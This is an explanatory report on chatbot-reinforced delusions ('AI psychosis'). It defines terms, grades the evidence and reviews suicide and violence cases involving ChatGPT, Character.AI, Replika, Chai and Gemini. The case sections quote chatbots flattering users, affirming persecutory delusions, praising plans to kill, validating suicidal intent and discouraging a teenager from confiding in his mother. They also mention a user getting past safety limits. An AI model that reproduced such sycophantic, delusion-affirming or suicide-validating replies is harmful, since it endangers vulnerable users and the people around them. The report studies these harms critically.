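# Chatbot-reinforced delusions and users who took harmful action

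## What is a chatbot-reinforced delusion?

A chatbot-reinforced delusion is a delusion that a chatbot's replies helped to form, strengthen or sustain. Newspapers usually call this "AI psychosis", a phrase that spread in 2025 but is not a recognised diagnosis. The phrase is based on reports of people who talked at length with ChatGPT, Replika, Character.AI or a similar product and became increasingly convinced of a false or self-destructive belief. Some of them killed themselves, some attacked other people, and others made drastic decisions about their health, work or families. It is unclear whether the chatbots caused these outcomes or accompanied an illness that would have developed anyway.

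### Delusion and psychosis

In psychiatry, a delusion is a false belief that a person holds firmly despite contrary evidence. For example, a man convinced that his neighbours are spying on him might search his flat, find no microphone, and conclude that they have hidden it well. *An Echo Chamber of One* (Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues, 2026) compares the definitions in the two main diagnostic manuals. The American DSM-5-TR defines a delusion as a fixed belief that conflicting evidence does not change, and the World Health Organization's ICD-11 also requires the belief to be outside what is normal in the person's culture.

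Psychosis is broader than delusion. It is a loss of contact with reality that can include delusions, hallucinations and disordered thought. For example, a woman who has not slept for several nights might hear someone call her from an empty kitchen, answer, and be unable to speak coherently. Keith Sakata, a psychiatrist at the University of California San Francisco, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that drug use, trauma, sleep deprivation, fever and conditions like schizophrenia can all trigger psychosis.

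In the National Academy of Medicine's *What is AI Psychosis?*, Ragy Girgis, a Columbia University psychiatrist who studies early psychosis, explains that clinicians rate unusual ideas on a scale from 0 to 6. A score of 1 or 2 is typical of healthy people, 3 to 5 marks a problem that falls short of delusion, and only 6, complete conviction, is a delusion. Someone who is 99% sure still has some doubt that another person can work on. A chatbot could raise a user's conviction from 20% to 30% and do some harm without producing a delusion. Several people in the press accounts may never have reached 6. *ChatGPT psychosis?* (Dolan, 2025) retells a New York Times report about Eugene Torres, a Manhattan accountant who spent up to 16 hours a day discussing with ChatGPT the idea that reality is a simulation. He then realised that something was wrong and stepped back.

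In *Rethinking AI Psychosis*, Nielsen and Osler (2026) point out that the criterion of "fixed belief" does not cleanly separate delusions from religious experience, superstition or conspiracy thinking, and that diagnostic manuals usually leave "psychosis" undefined. If no clinician examined the user, "delusion" can only describe how the belief appeared to others.

### The label "AI psychosis"

Many researchers avoid the popular phrase "AI psychosis", partly because "psychosis" suggests more than the cases show. Au Yeung and colleagues compared the reports with the recognised groups of psychotic symptoms and found that delusions were the most common feature, hallucinations were rare, and classical thought disorder was not prominent. James MacCabe, a professor of psychosis studies at King's College London, told Wired in September 2025 that "AI delusional disorder" would be a better name, according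 to *AI psychosis, AI delusional disorder*, a post on a linguists' mailing list. The objection that "psychosis" suggests too much is the weaker one, since Girgis counts a delusion alone as a psychotic symptom.

A more serious fault is that the label covers too much. Nielsen and Osler found it applied to people who thought a chatbot had put them in touch with angels, people who fell in love with one, and patients whose existing illness grew worse. An earlier definition by Au Yeung's group included any worsening of psychiatric symptoms after heavy use. Nielsen and Osler object that this definition would count more worry and less sleep in a patient with an anxiety disorder as psychosis. John Torous, a Harvard psychiatrist, complains in the Harvard Gazette's *What to make of 'AI psychosis'?* (2026) that any case involving AI now gets the name, which obscures the people for whom it may be accurate.

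Torous and two co-authors sort the cases by the chatbot's role instead. The chatbot is a *catalyst* when it triggers symptoms in someone with no history of psychosis, and an *amplifier* when it worsens an illness that doctors have already documented. It is a *co-author* when its replies gradually build a story that encourages the user to take risks. It is the *object* when the delusion is about the chatbot, such as a belief that it has supernatural powers. A person who is developing schizophrenia and fixates on a chatbot in this way would probably fall ill without it. Such a delusion counts as chatbot-reinforced only if the chatbot's replies strengthened it.

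The term "AI psychosis" also implies a cause. Au Yeung and colleagues write "AI-associated psychosis" to avoid that, while *Delusional Experiences Emerging From AI Chatbot Interactions or "AI Psychosis"* uses the popular phrase only as a description. Psychiatrists disagree about whether the pattern should be a separate diagnosis. "Reinforced" is a narrower claim but still a causal one. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) notes that an encouraging reply does not by itself show that the user became more deluded than he would have after a different reply, because contradicting a delusion often fails too.

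### From the 2023 editorial to the reports of 2025

Delusions have long incorporated the technology of their day. Patients in earlier decades believed that the radio or television was sending them messages, and *AI psychosis is not a new threat* includes chatbots in this pattern. Torous sees chatbots as different because they do reply, whereas he can convincingly tell a patient that the television is not talking to them.

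Søren Dinesen Østergaard, a psychiatrist at Aarhus University in Denmark, experimented with ChatGPT after its release in late 2022 and warned of this danger in an August 2023 editorial in the journal *Schizophrenia Bulletin*, according to Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots*. As Dolan summarises the argument, a chatbot seems alive although the user knows it is a machine, and this tension could set off psychosis in people already prone to it, especially if the chatbot confirms far-fetched ideas. Østergaard imagined one user who believed that a foreign intelligence agency was watching him through the chatbot, and another who believed that he and ChatGPT had worked out a plan to save the planet.

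Østergaard had no verified cases at the time, and in *Chatbots and delusions* (2025) he conceded that the concern had been "merely based on speculation". But at least one relevant event had already taken place. In 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail set out to kill Queen Elizabeth II after a Replika character responded approvingly to his plan. Nielsen and Osler cite the case from the 2023 English court judgment.

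After the editorial appeared, users, relatives and journalists began writing to Østergaard about very long chats in which odd ideas had become convictions. Press coverage surged in 2025. In addition to the Torres story, Rolling Stone described a teacher's long-time partner who came to see ChatGPT as a divine mentor. In August, the Wall Street Journal reported on a 56-year-old man with a history of mental illness. ChatGPT had apparently confirmed his fear of a conspiracy, and the case ended in death. Many of the stories began with harmless conversation. Monthly views of the 2023 editorial rose from about 100 to more than 1,300 between May and June 2025, and that summer Østergaard published a sequel, *Generative Artificial Intelligence Chatbots and Delusions: From Guesswork to Emerging Cases*.

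The reports described the kinds of delusion he had predicted, including special missions and hidden enemies, but they did not establish how often these occurred. An early review by Morrin and colleagues found 17 potential cases in the media, but *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025) cautions that none was a clinically validated case report. Clinicians' impressions also differed. Sakata said in August 2025 that he had admitted a dozen people to hospital that year for psychosis after excessive time with AI. Torous expected a wave of such patients in his clinic but never saw one.

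### How a chatbot produces a reply

A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that has learned from vast amounts of text how to continue a text. When a user sends a message, the product combines the company's instructions, the conversation so far and the new message into one document, and the model writes its reply from that document. The model has no other information about the user. Its *context window* is the amount of text it can take into account. A user message and the reply make a *turn*, and at the next turn the product submits the document again, now one turn longer.

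Suppose a user writes that he has found a hidden code in the stock market, and the chatbot replies that the discovery is important. The chatbot then uses both messages when it writes later replies. *Technological folie à deux*, a paper named after the psychiatric term for a delusion that two people share, describes the resulting loop, in which a reply strengthens the user's belief, the user brings the stronger belief back into the conversation, and that belief shapes the next reply. If the conversation outgrows the context window, the oldest passages drop out or the product replaces them with a summary.

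Chatting with a model does not change it, and by default a new conversation contains nothing from earlier ones. *Memory* is a product feature that saves notes about the user or searches old conversations, then adds the notes or search results to the context window before the model writes. Most chatbots now have such a feature, according to Live Science's *AI hallucinations work both ways, study shows*. A belief the user expressed last month can therefore reappear as text in a new conversation.

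*Sycophancy* is a chatbot's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user regardless of the truth. Researchers attribute it largely to training on human ratings of replies. It can lead to a *delusional spiral*, in which the user and chatbot confirm each other's claims over many turns and the user becomes more confident in a false belief.

A *companion chatbot*, such as Replika, Chai or Character.AI, offers an ongoing relationship with a character, so affection and staying in role are part of the service. An *assistant chatbot*, such as ChatGPT or Gemini, is a general-purpose tool for questions, drafts and calculations. People do not always use these products as intended. Aarhus University recounts a Rolling Stone story about a man with severe mental illness who believed that he had made contact with a conscious being called Juliet through ChatGPT.

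### Conversation length, total exposure and memory

Press accounts tend not to distinguish between several meanings of "heavy use." *Conversation length* is the number of messages or turns in one continuous chat. *Total exposure* is all of a person's chatbot use over days or months, across separate conversations.

Two hypothetical users, Anna and Ben, each exchange 600 turns with a chatbot in a month. Anna uses a single chat, while Ben opens 60 chats of 10 turns each. By the end of Anna's chat, the context window may hold little except her own theory and the chatbot's approval of it. If Ben has memory switched off, each of his chats starts without any record of the earlier ones, although he still remembers them. If memory is on, his sixtieth chat can start with a note about his theory already in the context window, so his short chats begin to work like Anna's long one.

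If the length of a conversation causes the harm, a company could limit each conversation. That would do little for Ben if the cause is memory or the total hours of use. The published accounts seldom contain enough detail to identify the cause. Torres spent 16 hours a day with the chatbot, but that figure doesn't show how many chats he used. Torous names conversations of thousands of messages as a risk and says they can last for weeks or months, which might mean one chat or many.

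### Grades of evidence

Claims about what a chatbot did to a user rest on five kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Published or examined chat log | The words on both sides and their order | What the user believed; whether the log is complete |
| Court finding | A fact that a court accepted after weighing the evidence | Anything the court did not need to decide, often including the chatbot's share |
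| Clinical case report | Symptoms, medical history, drug use and recovery | Whether other patients are similar; what the chatbot wrote, if the clinicians saw no log |
| Allegation in a lawsuit | What one side says it can prove, often with extracts from a log | Whether it is true; what the other side would quote |
| Press account | What users, relatives or doctors told a reporter | Often the medical history and the full conversation |

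This ranking is rough because the best source depends on the question. A log is the best evidence of what the chatbot wrote, but a psychiatrist who examined the patient can better judge whether he was psychotic. The strongest reports include both kinds of evidence. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* is one of the first clinical case reports to include the content of the patient's exchanges with the chatbot. It also documents substance use, another possible cause of the psychosis.

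Each claim is graded separately, so one case can have several grades. Sakata is a psychiatrist, and most of his dozen patients showed him transcripts, but his description of them is graded as a press account because he gave it to reporters and readers cannot check the records. Plaintiffs may quote a genuine chat log in a lawsuit and draw a disputed conclusion from it. Neither a settlement nor a judge's decision to let the suit proceed is a finding that the allegations are true.

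Østergaard has asked for clinical descriptions because press stories are not enough, and Torous warns that such stories may leave out a family history of schizophrenia. The research literature does not yet fill the gap. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* found seven articles on AI psychosis, of which six were conceptual and one tested chatbots on invented cases. In August 2026, Au Yeung and colleagues still described the evidence as media reports, individual case reports and early observational data.

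### Reinforcing and informing

A chatbot can also contribute to harm by giving a user true or false information without strengthening any belief or plan the user already had. In 2025, physicians described a sixty-year-old man who had consulted ChatGPT about his diet, replaced table salt with a toxic substitute, and developed paranoia and hallucinations. His case is outside the scope of this report because poisoning caused his psychosis, rather than repeated agreement from the chatbot.

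A case belongs in this category when the chatbot's replies reinforced a belief or an intention, even if the intention did not rest on a delusion. Girgis notes that a chatbot that reinforces suicidal thoughts is not, strictly, producing AI psychosis, but he groups the two because he sees the same mechanism in both. For example, a man may suspect that his employer has tapped his phone and want to confront him. A reply that gives only the address of the head office informs the man without reinforcing his belief or his intention. If the reply also calls his suspicion well founded, it reinforces the belief, and if it praises his decision to go there tonight, it reinforces the intention. Real conversations often mix all three, and usually the only way to tell which the user received is to read the log.

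## What happened in the cases that ended in suicide?

Most public debate about chatbots and suicide concerns five deaths between 2023 and 2025. Two of the five people appear to have had delusions: a Belgian man who used Chai, and Joe Ceccanti, an American who used ChatGPT. Adam Raine and Zane Shamblin also used ChatGPT, but their families describe despair without loss of contact with reality, and allege that the chatbot validated that despair. The case of Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old who used Character.AI, is harder to classify.

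Relatives are the main source of information in all five cases. They chose which passages of the chats to make public, and in four cases they sued. By late December 2025, none of the wrongful-death suits against OpenAI had reached trial, and the full conversations were not public, according to a Washington Post report that Currier (2025) quotes on an ethics blog.

### The Belgian man who used Chai

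In early 2023 a Belgian man in his thirties killed himself after six weeks of conversations with Eliza, a character on the companion app Chai. His widow showed the chat logs to journalists. She said that he had become extremely anxious about climate change and that the chatbot had become an outlet for him. He came to believe that if he sacrificed his life, AI would save the planet in return. Eliza reportedly encouraged the idea and asked in one reply why he had not acted sooner.

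Fear of climate change is common and is not a delusion. His belief in the supposed bargain was different, because it was false and few people around him would have shared it. But calling it a delusion relies on the logs and the widow's account rather than on a clinical examination. A press account, supported by logs that reporters saw, provides fairly good evidence of what the chatbot wrote but weaker evidence of the man's health before the six weeks began.

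Chai's founder acknowledged the death and said the company was working to make the model safer. As an example, the company showed journalists a screenshot of a conversation about suicide with "helpful text" underneath, which Chai had added only after the man died.

### Sewell Setzer and Character.AI

Sewell Setzer III, from Florida, died in February 2024. He had used Character.AI for about ten months and had become attached to a chatbot that played Daenerys Targaryen, a character from *Game of Thrones*. A few months before his death, after he had started using the app, a therapist diagnosed him with anxiety and a mood disorder. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the developer, Character Technologies, in October 2024. She alleges that he became increasingly isolated and told the chatbot about suicidal thoughts, and that in their last conversations it replied with an affectionate message urging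 him to come to it as soon as possible.

A chatbot playing a fictional queen might write such a line in a conversation unrelated to death, so Garcia's claim depends on the earlier messages in which her son mentioned suicide. It is also unclear whether he believed he could literally join the character, which would be a delusion, or knew he was playing a part.

Character Technologies denied the allegations in court, as Tuquero (2025) reported for the fact-checking site PolitiFact. In May 2025 a federal judge rejected the developers' motion to dismiss. She said she was "not prepared" at that stage to hold that the chatbot's output was protected speech, but she did not decide what had caused the death. After Sewell died and before Garcia sued, the company added a pop-up that points users who mention self-harm to a crisis line. The public still knows about his chats only through the lawsuit's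 allegations and the log extracts included with them.

### Adam Raine and ChatGPT

The most detailed public record concerns Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from southern California who died on 11 April 2025. The *First Amended Complaint*, which the law firm Edelson PC filed for his parents, begins in September 2024, when he used ChatGPT (GPT-4o) for geometry, chemistry and Spanish grammar. In late autumn he wrote that he felt lonely and numb, and in December he told the chatbot that he found the thought of suicide calming. It replied that he was not alone and that many anxious people had similar thoughts.

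Adam's father later told Congress that ChatGPT had turned from a "homework helper" into a confidant and then a "suicide coach" (Fortune, 2025). Adam also discussed politics, philosophy, girls and family arguments with the chatbot, according to the Oman Observer.

Adam's parents allege that by March 2025 he averaged 3.7 hours a day on ChatGPT. Their lawyers put his use at a few dozen "chats" a day in January and more than 300 a day in April, and elsewhere at more than 650 messages a day. These figures are consistent if a "chat" means one message from Adam and the 650 messages include ChatGPT's replies. They would then measure his total exposure, but not the length of any single conversation. ChatGPT's memory was on by default, and he left it on.

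The parents also say that OpenAI's moderation software flagged 377 messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence. The rate rose from two or three flagged messages a week in December to more than 20 a week in April. But the software assigned a self-harm score of 0% to a photograph of his preparations on the last night. By the lawyers' count, Adam mentioned suicide 213 times and ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times. The count for ChatGPT is hard to interpret because a reply that names a suicide hotline would also count as a mention.

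Some of ChatGPT's replies in the complaint are sensible. On 10 March, when Adam asked whether he seemed suicidal, ChatGPT answered that he was describing suicidal ideation and that the part of him that hesitated was "worth listening to". The complaint then describes four suicide attempts between 22 March and 4 April. ChatGPT suggested medical attention after two of them but continued the conversation each time.

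The most damaging extracts concern Adam's contact with other people. After the second attempt, he wrote that he had tried to get his mother to notice an injury and that she had said nothing. ChatGPT treated her silence as support for his fear that nobody saw him, and said that it did see him. Three days later it told him it was "honestly wise" to avoid opening up to his mother for now. He then wrote that he wanted to leave something in his room so that someone would find it and stop him, and ChatGPT asked him not to leave it there. His parents allege that in April it responded approvingly to his plans, told him that he did not owe them his survival, and offered to help him write a note. They also allege that it gave him practical information about methods, including on the night he died.

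Tuquero, a reporter, saw portions of the transcripts that the family provided. In one, Adam called ChatGPT his only friend, and ChatGPT replied in 384 words, telling him that his brother knew only the version of Adam that Adam let him see. Most of the other exchanges come from extracts in a lawsuit, and the lawyers left out parts of them. They once replace ChatGPT's answer with a bracketed note that it at first resisted and provided crisis resources. They also date the exchange about what Adam owed his parents to both five days before his death and the day before it.

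**OpenAI's reply.** OpenAI answered the suit in November 2025. The company called the death a tragedy but said that a full reading of the chat history showed ChatGPT had not caused it, according to Insurance Journal (2025). It said that:

- ChatGPT had directed Adam to "crisis resources and trusted individuals more than 100 times";
- he had told the chatbot that he had had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it;
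- he had also told it that he had repeatedly asked people around him for help and that they had ignored him.

OpenAI also blamed the death on "misuse" of ChatGPT, according to *ChatGPT firm blames boy's suicide on 'misuse' of its technology* (Booth, 2025). The company's terms prohibit using the product for suicide or self-harm. OpenAI said that Adam had got past warnings by giving harmless reasons for his questions, and that he had found information about suicide elsewhere, including on another AI platform. Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, called OpenAI's filing "disturbing" and accused the company of trying to find fault in everyone else.

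The two sides disagree less about the facts than these statements suggest. The parents' complaint quotes Adam as writing that he had been suicidal since he was about 11, which supports OpenAI's claim that the thoughts came first. But the chatbot could still have made an existing condition worse. The family also accepts that ChatGPT referred him to help. Edelson PC writes that when he announced he would kill himself that night, ChatGPT responded with "gentle suggestions to reach out for help" and then kept talking.

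They dispute how useful the referrals were. The figure of 100 does not show whether the referrals came when Adam was in most danger, or what else each reply contained. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, a nonprofit focused on children's online safety, told Tuquero that mentioning a hotline while continuing the conversation does not interrupt harmful engagement. A referral to "trusted individuals" is also much less useful if another reply advises Adam not to confide in his mother. OpenAI has said that its safeguards can become less reliable in long chats. Its "misuse" argument concerns legal responsibility and has little bearing on how the replies affected Adam.

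The full transcripts could answer some of these questions. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI objected that the original complaint had used "selective portions" of the chats and said it had given the court the transcripts under seal. In an update on 17 December, OpenAI added that the family had chosen to keep only part of them sealed.

Nothing in the published extracts suggests that Adam had a delusion. He knew he was writing to ChatGPT, and his view that life was meaningless was a judgement about its value rather than a false belief about the world. His family claims that ChatGPT reinforced his despair and later his intention to die.

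### Zane Shamblin and ChatGPT

Zane Shamblin, a 23-year-old Texan who had recently finished a master's degree, died in July 2025. His parents' suit was one of seven that Tech Justice Law Project and the Social Media Victims Law Center filed against OpenAI in California on 6 November 2025. According to court documents that Tuquero describes, he first used ChatGPT for homework. His family says that casual conversations about recipes and coursework turned into intense emotional exchanges after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. Eventually he and the chatbot were writing "I love you" to each other.

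The Shamblins allege that ChatGPT caused their son's mental illness as well as his suicide, according to *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025), a review of the case by the law firm McGuireWoods. This goes further than the claim made by the Raines, whose son Adam had suicidal thoughts years before he used ChatGPT. To prove their claim, the Shamblins would need evidence beyond the chat log of when the illness began, such as medical records or accounts from people who knew their son before 2024.

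Zane's mother said he spent the last four hours of his life with ChatGPT, according to IBTimes UK's *Parents Sue ChatGPT After Son's Suicide*. The family alleges that he described his plan as he carried it out, and that the chatbot "reinforced his despair" and failed to intervene, according to The Express Tribune's *Seven lawsuits accuse ChatGPT of triggering suicidal thoughts and delusions* (2025). In some replies, it praised him and told him he was ready. CNN's reporters read nearly 70 pages of messages from that night and found that ChatGPT sent a crisis-line number only after several hours. The family's account of the preceding year rests more heavily on the lawsuit.

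The timing is also clearer than in the Raine case. The Raines' figures cover months of use across an unknown number of conversations, whereas Zane made his intention plain in one exchange of several hours. The danger was recognisable from that exchange alone. As with Adam, the public accounts do not describe a delusion, and exchanging affection with a chatbot does not show that a user thought it was human.

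Tech Justice Law describes Zane's parents as the first plaintiffs to accuse OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, of manslaughter. In November 2025 OpenAI said that it was reviewing the new filings to understand the details. This was much less specific than its response to the Raines, so there is no detailed public rebuttal from the company to compare with Zane's family's account of the final night.

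### Joe Ceccanti's return to ChatGPT

Joe Ceccanti died in August 2025, aged 48. His wife, Kate Fox, brought another of the seven suits. According to Tech Justice Law's *Fox v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman*, he was one of the earliest users of ChatGPT and had no problems with it at first. After the release of GPT-4o, he developed what the lawyers call "AI delusional disorder". Fox told reporters that he came to believe the chatbot was sentient. He went into hospital with a psychotic episode, then resumed using ChatGPT and stopped therapy before he killed himself.

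In the Belgian case, reporters could read the chatbot's replies, but no clinical examination supports the word "delusion". Clinicians did see Ceccanti while he was ill, during a hospital stay, but the public account gives more detail about his illness than about what ChatGPT wrote to him. His wife's lawyers blame the product's design, including the way it tracked past conversations. These claims are allegations in a lawsuit, supported by press interviews with his wife.

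He had used ChatGPT for years without trouble, and Fox's lawyers attribute the change to GPT-4o. But an illness that began in the same period for other reasons would produce the same sequence of events, especially if it led him to use the chatbot more. After leaving hospital, he resumed the chats and gave up treatment, and either could have contributed to a relapse. Suicide risk is also high after discharge from a psychiatric hospital, even among patients who have never used a chatbot.

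The logs could show whether ChatGPT urged him to continue therapy or supported his decision to leave it. If it supported that decision, the case for reinforcement would be much stronger, because the replies would have helped cut him off from the people best placed to question his belief. OpenAI said it was reviewing the new filings, which included this suit.

### Other deaths

Delusions also preceded the death of Jonathan Gavalas, a Gemini user who, according to his father's lawsuit, first tried to carry out an attack on others. The three cases below are less well documented, and the table lists allegations from the families' lawsuits.

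| Person | Chatbot and date of death | What the family alleges |
|---|---|---|
| Juliana Peralta, 13, Colorado | Character.AI, November 2023 | She confided suicidal thoughts to a character from a video game, while other characters often started sexually explicit conversations with her |
| Austin Gordon, 40, United States | ChatGPT; police found his body in November 2025 | He died after lengthy, emotional chats with a product that his mother calls "inherently dangerous" |
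| Mathias Habib, 15, Lebanon | ChatGPT, April 2026 | ChatGPT contributed to his death after discussions of nihilism, existentialism, death and suicide |

The Habib allegations resemble an early stage of the Raine chats. Adam had asked which philosophy matched his view that life was meaningless. ChatGPT explained nihilism and absurdism and asked what still mattered to him, and he answered that he lived for his family. ChatGPT gave him information in that exchange without endorsing suicide. Whether it encouraged Mathias therefore depends on how it replied when he turned from philosophy to his own death, not on the subject of their conversations.

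## What happened in the cases that ended in violence or drastic decisions?

Chatbots also featured in five well-known cases of violence or attempted violence between 2021 and 2025. In other cases, a user changed his medication, warned governments of an imaginary danger or set out to meet a woman who did not exist. Two of the attackers, Jaswant Singh Chail and Samuel Whittemore, survived and were prosecuted, so clinicians examined them and testified about what they had believed. The suicide cases have produced no comparable testimony.

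Whether the user or the chatbot first proposed the act also matters. Chail brought an existing plan to his chatbot, whereas Jonathan Gavalas's father alleges that Gemini gave his son one. A chatbot's approval of an existing plan may still do harm, but the user might have acted without it.

### Jaswant Singh Chail and Replika

On Christmas morning 2021, a police officer stopped Chail, then 19, in the private grounds of Windsor Castle. He was wearing a metal mask and carrying a loaded crossbow, and said he was there to kill the Queen. He later pleaded guilty to three offences, including one under the Treason Act 1842. In October 2023, at the Central Criminal Court in London, Mr Justice Hilliard sentenced him to nine years.

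The judge heard psychiatric evidence over six days before deciding on Chail's state of mind. *Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard* (2023) shows that Chail formed his plan well before he used the chatbot. He told a psychiatrist that he had conceived it in early 2021, mainly to avenge the 1919 Amritsar massacre. That spring he applied for police and army posts, partly to get close to the royal family. He bought the crossbow on 9 November and joined Replika on 2 December, where he created a character called Sarai.

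Three days later he told Sarai that he was an assassin. According to the BBC's *How a chatbot encouraged a man who wanted to kill the Queen*, the two exchanged more than 5,000 messages and chatted almost every night between 8 and 22 December. When he asked whether Sarai still loved him, knowing he was an assassin, it replied that it absolutely did. When he wrote that his purpose was to assassinate the Queen, it called this "very wise" and said he was well trained. On 22 December he asked whether he could go after his target earlier than planned, and it reassured him that he could.

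Sarai encouraged the attack but also helped to stop it, apparently not by design. On 11 December, when Chail said that he would probably die, the chatbot replied that it wanted to prevent that and that his purpose was to live. On Christmas Eve it told him that it would never let him die, although it also agreed that they would be together after his death. Chail told the police that he remembered the message about living while he was hiding in the castle grounds and gave himself up because of it. Hilliard accepted that this was why he had abandoned the plan.

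On 13 December Chail asked Sarai whether it thought he was mad, delusional or insecure, and it said it did not. Five days later he suggested that it loved him only because of its programming. It replied that it was a robot "through and through", but told him the next day that their love was real. Professor Blackwood, the prosecution's psychiatrist, took such questions as a sign that Chail could still tell fantasy from reality. Dr Hafferty, who had treated Chail, thought he did not accept the answers. The judge preferred Dr Hafferty's view and found that Chail's belief that he was communicating with an angel through the app was a delusion.

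The judge's findings on timing limit how much Replika can explain. He thought Chail could have become psychotic no earlier than September 2021, and accepted that he was psychotic by 25 December. But the idea of killing the Queen "was not itself a product of mental illness", because it came before the psychosis. Chail had also reported hearing a female voice since childhood, and he came to believe that the voice and the app were the same person, so Replika may have changed the form of an experience he already had.

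The judge made no finding on how much the chatbot contributed. Blackwood thought its supportive replies might have bolstered Chail's intentions, and Dr Brown, another psychiatrist who had treated him, thought Chail's loneliness and depression made him especially vulnerable to encouragement. Chail told Brown that the prospect of joining Sarai after death was quite a big motive. These are expert opinions and a defendant's account, but a court tested them alongside the messages, which makes this the best-documented of the violent cases. The judge ordered Chail to stay in Broadmoor, a high-security hospital, until he was well enough for prison.

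### Samuel Whittemore and ChatGPT

On 19 February 2025, Whittemore, aged 34, killed his wife, Margaux, and seriously injured his mother at his parents' home in Readfield, Maine. A judge later ruled that he was not criminally responsible and committed him to a state psychiatric hospital. Melissa Jankowski, a forensic psychologist working for the state, testified that he had bipolar I disorder with psychotic features and was having a manic episode during the attack. He had never been diagnosed with a mental illness before. A psychiatrist for the defence said he had believed that robots were taking over the earth and that his wife had become part machine.

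Jankowski testified that Whittemore had told her he used ChatGPT for up to 14 hours a day before the attack. He said he talked to it as a companion and that it told him he was smart, special and doing OK. She said that work stress and his focus on AI appeared to have contributed to his instability.

The court record has much stronger evidence about Whittemore's illness than about ChatGPT's possible role. Its account of the chatbot's replies relies on Whittemore's memory, and he was psychotic at the time. The general reassurance he recalled does little to show whether ChatGPT endorsed his belief about machines. The published testimony contains no exchange about harming his wife, so there is no evidence that either he or the chatbot raised the act. Mania can also keep a person awake and absorbed in one activity for most of the day, so the 14 hours may have been an early symptom of the episode,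 a contribution to it, or both. The judge had to decide whether Whittemore could understand that what he did was wrong, which did not require a ruling on ChatGPT.

### Alexander Taylor and "Juliet"

Alexander Taylor, a 35-year-old from Port St. Lucie, Florida, was the man in the Rolling Stone story who believed he had found a conscious being called Juliet through ChatGPT. Police shot him dead on 25 April 2025. His father, Kent, described the months before his death in the local television station WPTV's *Port St. Lucie father warns of AI concerns after son's deadly encounter*. Taylor first used AI to write a dystopian novel about corporations taking over the world. He then wanted to build a chatbot that would mimic the human soul, and he left behind notebooks containing hundreds of printed messages.

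*ChatGPT Encouraged Man as He Swore to Kill Sam Altman*, by Al-Sibai, summarises what Rolling Stone found in Taylor's transcripts. Taylor fed Orthodox Christian texts to ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek, and learned how to get past their safety limits. ChatGPT began writing as Juliet, whom he considered his lover for just under two weeks. Then, in Juliet's voice, it described OpenAI murdering her.

Two accounts differ on who first proposed revenge, though in both the grievance came from the chatbot. Kent Taylor says Juliet told his son it was in pain and asked him to avenge it. In the version Gizmodo took from The New York Times, ChatGPT told the son that OpenAI had killed Juliet, and he vowed to kill the company's executives. The son himself wrote the threat against OpenAI's Sam Altman, and ChatGPT answered that he was right to be angry and to want blood.

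Taylor never attacked anyone at the company. On 25 April his father, Kent, told him the chatbot was only an echo chamber for his own thoughts, and Taylor punched him. Kent called the police. While they were on their way, Taylor wrote to ChatGPT that he would make the officers shoot him, and he then charged at them with a knife. Kent criticizes the police for not sending a crisis team, while the local police chief says the officers had no time for a less lethal response.

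Illness partly explains what happened. Kent Taylor says his son had diagnoses of bipolar disorder and schizophrenia, although Futurism describes the illness as bipolar disorder with schizoaffective symptoms. The son had also stopped taking his medication without his father's knowledge. Because he had deliberately weakened the safety limits, his transcripts are better evidence of what ChatGPT wrote to him than of what it would have written to an ordinary user. The role of other products is somewhat unclear, since Kent told WPTV that he had called "Claude AI" the echo chamber in their quarrel, but the published replies about revenge came from ChatGPT.

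The Times article that made the case widely known in June 2025 also described a less serious assault. Raw Story's *'You were supposed to break'* retells how Allyson, a 29-year-old mother who felt neglected in her marriage, began using ChatGPT to contact what she took to be a higher plane. She came to believe that a nonphysical being there was her true partner. When her husband confronted her about the chats, she attacked him, and she faced domestic abuse charges. She told the newspaper that she was not crazy. Nothing in this account suggests that ChatGPT raised the idea of violence.

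### Stein-Erik Soelberg and ChatGPT

On 5 August 2025, police in Greenwich, Connecticut, found the bodies of Suzanne Adams, 83, and her son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, 56. He had killed her and then himself. Soelberg, a former technology marketing executive, had moved in with his mother after his divorce in 2018. Police reports from late 2018 onwards describe drinking and suicide threats and attempts, so his troubles began years before ChatGPT existed.

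Many of his chats are public because he posted videos of them on Instagram and YouTube, which The Wall Street Journal used to reconstruct the case. He called ChatGPT "Bobby" and considered it his best friend. The newspaper reported that he also kept ChatGPT's memory feature on.

The posted replies agree with one suspicion after another:

- When Soelberg thought that new packaging on a vodka bottle pointed to a poisoning plot, ChatGPT wrote that it fitted a covert attempt to kill him.
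- When he said that his mother had tried to drug him through his car's air vents, it believed him.
- When he asked it to search a restaurant receipt for hidden messages, it found symbols that it connected with his mother and a demon.

ChatGPT also proposed a way to test whether his mother was spying on him. It told him he was not insane and his risk of delusion was "near zero". Keith Sakata, the San Francisco psychiatrist, saw paranoia and persecution in the chats, both common themes in psychosis.

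None of the public chats shows Soelberg and ChatGPT discussing killing his mother or himself. They do show ChatGPT affirming a persecutory delusion about his mother, whom he later killed, but they don't support the claim in some headlines that the chatbot persuaded him to commit murder. However, Soelberg chose which chats to post and may have left out some in which he or the chatbot brought up killing.

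The bank that administers Adams's estate sued OpenAI in December 2025. The bank alleges that ChatGPT accepted "every seed" of her son's delusional thinking and built those ideas into a world in which he was a warrior with a divine purpose. Unlike the Raines, the estate has not seen the complete chat history, which it says OpenAI has refused to provide, according to the Associated Press.

### Jonathan Gavalas and Gemini

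Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old American, killed himself on 2 October 2025. His father, Joel, sued Google the following March. Joel alleges that Gemini convinced Jonathan that it was his sentient wife and that he was carrying out a covert plan to free it while federal agents pursued him. He also claims that Gemini directed Jonathan to cause a "catastrophic accident" close to Miami's international airport and to leave no witnesses or records behind (O'Brien, 2026, *Google Gemini was a deadly ‘AI wife’ for this 36-year-old*).

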